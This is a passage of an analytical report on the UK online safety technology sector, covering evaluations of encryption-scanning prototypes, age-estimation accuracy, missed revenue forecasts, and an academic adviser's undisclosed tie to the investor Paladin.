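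Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, reviewed the results in *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023). Boiten had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its grant and had collaborated with one of its researchers, so was not a detached judge of the evaluators. Boiten's main complaint was that the evaluators were given no access to code or testing, so they could not establish how often any prototype was wrong. They could see, however, that the developers had generally made no provision for false positives at scale or for appeals.

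Because the law tightly restricts who may hold abuse images, several prototypes looked instead for adult pornography, or for nudity together with a young face. Boiten pointed out that this would produce many false alarms and miss pictures without a face. Most of the developers also presented it as a selling point that their technology could be reused for other material, which is what privacy campaigners fear. The security researcher Ross Anderson, who had argued against client-side scanning since 2021, concluded in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs still considered harmful* that no prototype came close to meeting reasonable requirements for efficacy and privacy.

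The government argued that people need not choose between privacy and child protection. The UK government's *Delivery and impact* says the projects set out to prove that better detection was possible "whilst upholding user privacy". Five months and £85,000 is not much for such a task, and the failure of five prototypes does not show that every later one will fail. But even a perfect scanner would have to examine every private picture, so better software would not solve the confidentiality problem. The fund's second round, which began in June 2023, dealt with a narrower problem. According to PUBLIC's *Safety Tech Challenge Fund 2 evaluation*, it paid three companies to detect or disrupt links that lead offenders to abuse material.

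The dispute continues because Ofcom can now require platforms to use accredited detection technology. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) argues that such a requirement would probably mean client-side scanning and would breach users' human rights. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) recommends REPHRAIN's criteria for judging such tools and rejects client-side scanning altogether.

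These objections do not apply to every product in the 2020 study. They hardly apply to public posts, and they are weaker for a tool that warns the user without reporting to anyone. Boiten noted that one of the five prototypes, SafeToWatch, avoided some of the surveillance problems because it only gave advice. Snap's default setting against adult strangers needs no scanning.

### Telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old

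The technology for estimating age from a face has improved. NIST, the American standards institute, tested six algorithms in 2024 and found that their performance varied widely. By October of that year, the best average error was just under 2.8 years, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. An error of that size hardly matters for a 40-year-old, but it can put a 15-year-old on the wrong side of an age limit.

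Services can reduce the risk with a "challenge age". For a product restricted to adults, the service might ask anyone who appears younger than 25 for further proof. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm in NIST's test of this approach had a false positive rate of 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, so roughly 17 of every 1,000 under-age people would still pass. The drawback is that many adults in their early twenties have to produce a document.

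Laboratory scores also apply only if a service uses the software properly. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Some services had not used a challenge age, or had left out liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. Ofcom had serious doubts about some systems that infer age from a user's behaviour, and thought they might have failed to identify large numbers of children. It found little sign that children were getting round the checks, but warned that children might not admit to it. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks.

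That report concerned age checks that separate children from adults at 18. The planned social media ban needs checks at 16, which is a harder age to verify. According to Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation*, Ofcom had earlier declined to recommend checks that separate younger children from older ones because it had little independent evidence that they worked. By June 2026, Ofcom considered checks at 16 technically feasible. But in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, Griffiths (2026) warned on Ofcom's behalf that fewer methods were available than at 18 and that accuracy would be a challenge for users close to 16. Credit card checks, for instance, don't work for people too young to have a credit card.

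In October, Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), which named four suitable methods. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* lists them as facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID. If a service sets a challenge age of 20, asking everybody who looks younger for more proof, it will ask most 16- and 17-year-olds, and Ofcom expects that those without valid photo ID will have to take action to get online. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that many adults will have to verify their age too.

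## Growth forecasts, government promotion and investment advice

Companies that sell age checks stand to gain from the social media ban. The 2020 study predicted that online safety law would bring customers to the whole safety tech sector. It presented the sector as an opportunity for the British economy as well as a way to protect people. The 70 companies on its list earned an estimated £226 million in 2019 and employed about 1,700 people in the UK, according to the UK government. Their revenue had grown by about 35% a year since 2016, and outside investment had risen from £6 million in 2015 to £51 million in 2019. The study forecast that revenue could exceed £1 billion by the mid-2020s.

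Four companies, SuperAwesome, SafeToNet, Crisp and Yoti, had raised about £109 million of the roughly £150 million invested in the sector between 2015 and March 2020.

### What the industry asked for

The study made ten recommendations and attributed the main ones to its interviewees, many of whom sold safety tech. They wanted a trade association, help with exports, grants, more purchases by public bodies and better access to data for training and testing detectors. Some also suggested tax credits or regulation to encourage platforms to buy. The last recommendation, for research to test products already on the market and evaluate "what works", was less obviously in the sellers' interest.

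The suppliers formed their trade body, the Online Safety Tech Industry Association, in April 2020, a month before the study appeared. Ian Stevenson, the head of Cyan Forensics, chaired it. On publication day, the UK government's *New report reveals UK as world leader in online safety innovation* announced a network for suppliers, an online trade fair, an export scheme and plans for a sector strategy. Consequential & Considered Capital's *Safety Tech Academy Discovery Report* (2022) records that the Knowledge Transfer Network, which connects businesses with researchers, then created the suppliers' network. The Safety Tech Challenge Fund and the Online Safety Data Initiative later responded to the requests for grants and data.

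The results are mixed. By the UK government's 2026 update, an estimated 59% of suppliers were exporting, whereas 47% had some international presence in 2020. Public bodies awarded £48 million of contracts in 2024, double the 2023 total, although some paid for research (Ofcom alone issued 18 contracts for surveys and user studies). Data is still hard to get. X and other platforms have restricted access to the posts that suppliers used to train their detectors, and small companies struggle to obtain the face and voice recordings they need. REPHRAIN's evaluation of the five encryption prototypes came closest to what the study had recommended on "what works", but the evaluators could not test the code.

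### A billion pounds by the mid-2020s

The study presents three scenarios for revenue up to 2024, with the caveat that it might be too early to make projections. Starting from £226 million, revenue would reach £562 million after five years of growth at 20% a year, or £1,013 million if growth continued at 35%. If growth rose to 50% a year from 2021, revenue would reach about £1.5 billion.

| Year | At 20% a year | At 35% a year | Official estimate | Growth on previous year |
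|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £226m | £226m | £226m | – |
| 2020 | £271m | £305m | £314m | 39% |
| 2021 | £325m | £412m | £381m | 21% |
| 2022 | £391m | £556m | £456m | 20% |
| 2023 | £469m | £751m | £623m | 37% |
| 2024 | £562m | £1,013m | £704m | 13% |

Actual revenue was therefore about 30% below the middle scenario in 2024 and well above the lowest one. It had grown by about 25.5% a year since 2019, which is fast for any industry. The government's 2020 press release had said that revenue could exceed £1 billion "by 2025", but the sector would have needed to grow by 42% in a single year to do that.

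The 2026 update forecasts £796 million for 2025 and £1,016 million for 2027. Both figures add 13% a year to the 2024 total, continuing the latest growth rate, much as the middle scenario did in 2020. The sector has grown by 35% or more in only two of the five years since.

The timing of the Online Safety Act could explain why growth fell short of the original forecast's 50% scenario, which assumed that new pressures would speed growth up, but not why it fell short of the 35% scenario, which assumed that growth would carry on as before. Parliament did not pass the Act until 2023, and companies' main duties under it began in 2025. Most of the accounts behind the 2024 estimate cover financial years that ended in 2023 or 2024, so they mostly predate enforcement. Since age checks multiplied in late 2025, the estimate for that year may well turn out too low.

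Changes in what the researchers counted also affect the comparison. In the first year after the study, the number of companies rose from 70 to 100, according to the law firm Wiggin (2021). Revenue rose slightly more slowly, so average revenue per company fell slightly. By the 2026 update there were 145 companies. Fifteen had joined since the previous edition, some new and others older companies that had begun to focus more on online safety. Thirteen had left because they had closed, been acquired or stopped offering safety tech in the UK.

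The researchers also revised their categories in 2023, adding products that deal with fraudulent advertising and online commerce. The UK government called the revisions minor, and the 2026 update does not estimate how much revenue they added to the total. A wider definition can only raise the total, so the shortfall was probably somewhat larger on the 2020 definition. Takeovers, however, lower the total if a buyer's accounts absorb revenue that the researchers used to count.

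The official figures are not adjusted for inflation, so they overstate real growth. UK consumer prices rose by about 24% between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 prices, the £704 million is worth roughly £570 million, which means real growth of about 20% a year.

The study's investment forecasts have fared worse. It predicted that Britain would produce a safety tech "unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion, and that three others might follow in the early 2020s. The 2026 update does not mention one. The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sectoral Analysis 2021* (2021) described the purchase of SuperAwesome by Epic Games, an American games company, as a sign of maturity. It put investment in 2020 at £39 million. By 2024 annual investment had fallen to £24 million, less than half the 2019 total. The 2026 update attributes this to higher interest rates and a wider fall in technology investment,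 and notes that investment in British cybersecurity also fell that year.

### Revenue and protection

None of these figures measures how much harm the products prevent. The 2020 study said the products were "likely to have made a positive difference to the lives of millions", but did not try to count those people or describe the difference. Revenue can rise because products protect more people or because there is more harm to deal with. The 2026 update, for example, lists deepfakes among the sector's growth drivers.

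Some of the revenue comes from protecting brands. Perspective Economics searched suppliers' websites for customers and partners and found that platform-level companies named 30 retailers and 22 food and drink businesses, but only 12 games companies. In one case study cited in the update, the dating app Hinge reportedly cut the cost of winning customers by 19% by moderating toxic comments on its advertisements. This moderation may also spare readers some abuse, but the benefit promoted in the case study is cheaper advertising.

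The update also lists platforms' in-house tools among the factors that may reduce demand. If a social network redesigns its service so that strangers cannot reach children, it may need to buy fewer grooming detectors. Children would be safer, but the sector's revenue would fall. Aiken's two causes, safer design and a larger safety tech industry, can therefore conflict, and market figures measure only the size of the industry.

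### Paladin's reports

Aiken began advising an investor well before she advised the government. Paladin Capital Group (2015) announced in November 2015 that she had joined its Strategic Advisory Group, which advises the firm's investment team. The firm was then opening a European fund for companies that defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

In 2022 Paladin Capital Group published a report on the American safety tech market, which Aiken wrote with Sam Donaldson, who had led the UK study. It added a "cyber-physical" category for harm that crosses between the digital and physical worlds. Paladin later wrote in a summary that Aiken's research had found the industry had raised more than $1 billion in capital. By December 2023, the firm was describing the report as evidence of "an emerging billion-dollar US market" (Paladin Capital Group, 2023).

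Paladin then commissioned annual international reports from PUBLIC, a consultancy that works mainly with governments, with support from Perspective Economics and Aiken. The reports' headline figures are hard to reconcile.

| Report | Providers | Money raised | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 537 | $4.8bn in three years | Nearly 17,000 |
| 2024 | 402 "dedicated" | $6.3bn, apparently the total to date | 15,700 |
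| 2025 | 847, of which 76% "dedicated" | $1.1bn in the year | More than 40,000 |

PUBLIC's *The International State of Safety Tech 2024* (2024) counted 402 dedicated providers. The 2025 figure is about 644 (76% of 847), which would be a rise of 60% in one year. Most of that rise must come from counting different companies, because PUBLIC's *International State of Safety Tech* (2025) widened the definition of safety tech to include identity, financial fraud, cyber-physical safety, and AI safety and assurance.

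The job figures show most clearly how much the new definition matters. Paladin's December 2025 release reports 2% growth among existing firms since 2024. Applied to the 15,700 jobs in the previous report, that rate gives about 16,000. On this rough estimate, some 24,000 of the 40,000 jobs are at companies that the 2024 report did not count.

According to the release's headline, safety tech's "market value" exceeded $1 billion in 2025, but the figure beneath it is the amount invested, which rose from $792 million in 2024 to $1.1 billion. Market value normally means what customers spend or what the companies are worth. In the UK in 2024, safety tech companies earned 29 times as much from customers as they raised from investors.

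Paladin Capital Group also says that AI safety, security and assurance attracted more than $927 million. This category covers the risks of generative AI, the security of models, and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The figure comes directly after the totals for 2024 and 2025 in the release, but the release doesn't state what period it covers. If it covers 2025 alone, AI accounts for 84% of that year's investment and everything else raised about $173 million, so the older parts of the sector probably shrank. If it covers the years since 2023, for which PUBLIC gives a total of $2.7 billion, AI's share is about a third.

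Investment rose by $308 million between 2024 and 2025. On the first reading, AI accounts for more than the whole rise, unless it had already attracted large sums in 2024. On the second reading, AI could still account for the whole rise, but the published totals are not enough to tell. It is also unclear whether the researchers recalculated the 2024 figure under the new definition.

It is also unclear whether 2025 was a record year. The 2023 report's total of $4.8 billion over three years averages $1.6 billion a year, well above the $1.1 billion for 2025. But PUBLIC's later total of $2.7 billion since 2023 leaves only about $800 million for 2023 after subtracting the amounts for 2024 and 2025. The researchers may have changed their methods or their list of companies, and either change would make a long-term trend unreliable.

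### Should safety tech include AI safety?

There is a reasonable case for the wider definition. In an article promoted in Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin's Chief Scientist Safety Tech Dr. Mary Aiken Op-Ed*, Aiken discussed how Grok, X's chatbot, had produced sexualised images of real women. She argued that other systems could do the same and that governments should treat this as a global problem. These images harmed the women in them, and a tool that stops a chatbot from making such images protects people as directly as one that removes them afterwards. It is also closer to safety by design because it acts earlier.

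Model security products, by contrast, protect a system by stopping attackers from stealing or tampering with a model. They may benefit people indirectly, as a good firewall does. Aiken and Paladin have always distinguished safety tech from cybersecurity. If the definition of safety tech includes model security, that distinction becomes much less useful, and a large investment in securing business software could appear as progress in keeping people safe.

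The new definition also suits Paladin's existing business. Paladin Capital Group's *AI Investing* says the firm has backed companies that make AI more trustworthy "for years". The firm led a $4 million investment in Dam Secure, a start-up that secures AI-generated code for businesses. Paladin was therefore reporting a boom in a field where it had already invested. This doesn't show that it asked for the new definition, and any researcher studying online harm in 2025 would have had to consider AI.

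### The adviser and the investor

Aiken's advice to the government raises a separate question about disclosure. Her biography in the 2020 study lists posts at two universities, her role at Europol and several professional memberships, but omits Paladin, which she had joined four and a half years earlier. The government's press release described her contribution and Davidson's as "independent" and named only the University of East London.

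Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech*, a notice about the new study, introduced Aiken as its expert adviser and described the study's subject as the "growth and potential of this emerging sector for investors".

Paladin had announced the connection in 2015, and Aiken mentioned it in her 2019 essay. She may also have told DCMS privately. But readers of the study had to look elsewhere to learn that one of its academic advisers also advised an investment firm, which could have been added to her biography in one line. Paladin's own reports are clearer about the connection. PUBLIC's *The International State of Safety Tech 2025* (2025) names Paladin as the commissioner and gives Aiken's title there.

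At the time of the study, Paladin's main interest was cybersecurity, and there is no evidence that it then owned a stake in any of the 70 companies. By 2023 it had at least one investment in the wider field. Its chief investment officer, Chris Steed, told The Wall Street Journal about a portfolio company whose software detects false claims about businesses, and detecting disinformation is one of the categories in the UK study. Paladin does not say in its releases or its profile of Aiken whether it pays her or whether she has a share in its funds, which would affect how serious the conflict is.

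By December 2023 Aiken was speaking of "those of us in the Safety Tech industry". The phrase fairly describes someone with her job at Paladin, but three years earlier the government had presented her as an independent academic.

Her defenders can point out that a new industry needs somebody to measure it. Companies told the 2020 researchers that investors regarded safety tech as "soft" or less commercial than cybersecurity. One supplier recalled investors asking how much money it would make them in ten years. The supplier could not answer, but could tell them how many children it would have helped. Reliable figures could help such companies raise money, and investors have reasons to want them too. Aiken also only advised on the UK study, and Perspective Economics produced its revenue figures.

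That consultancy has been willing to report bad news. Its 2026 update for the government recorded slower growth, no new jobs overall and a 43% fall in investment. The update also cites findings from the 2024 report that Paladin commissioned, including a 4% fall in jobs worldwide and an expected fall of two-thirds in the value of investment deals. Paladin Capital Group's *Annual Report Finds 14% Year-on-Year Increase in Number of Global Safety Tech* (2024) led with the growth in providers and the $6.3 billion. It left out both of those falls and mentioned only a "cooling global investment landscape".

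Steed drew the convenient conclusion from the same report that the industry "needs more external investment to continue to thrive". The release supported this with the finding that 63% of providers had already received some. This is weak support, because an investment firm could have used almost any percentage to make the same point.

The conflict of interest therefore shows more clearly in how Paladin promoted the research than in the research itself, but few outsiders can check either. Perspective Economics measures the sector for both the government and Paladin. PUBLIC, which leads the research for Paladin, also helped with the government's 2026 update and evaluated the second round of the government's Challenge Fund. In 2020, PUBLIC's chief executive urged investors to "take note" of the sector in the government's press release. Paladin could answer much of the concern by publishing the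 names of all 847 providers, marking those it has invested in, and giving each year's growth under both the old and new definitions.
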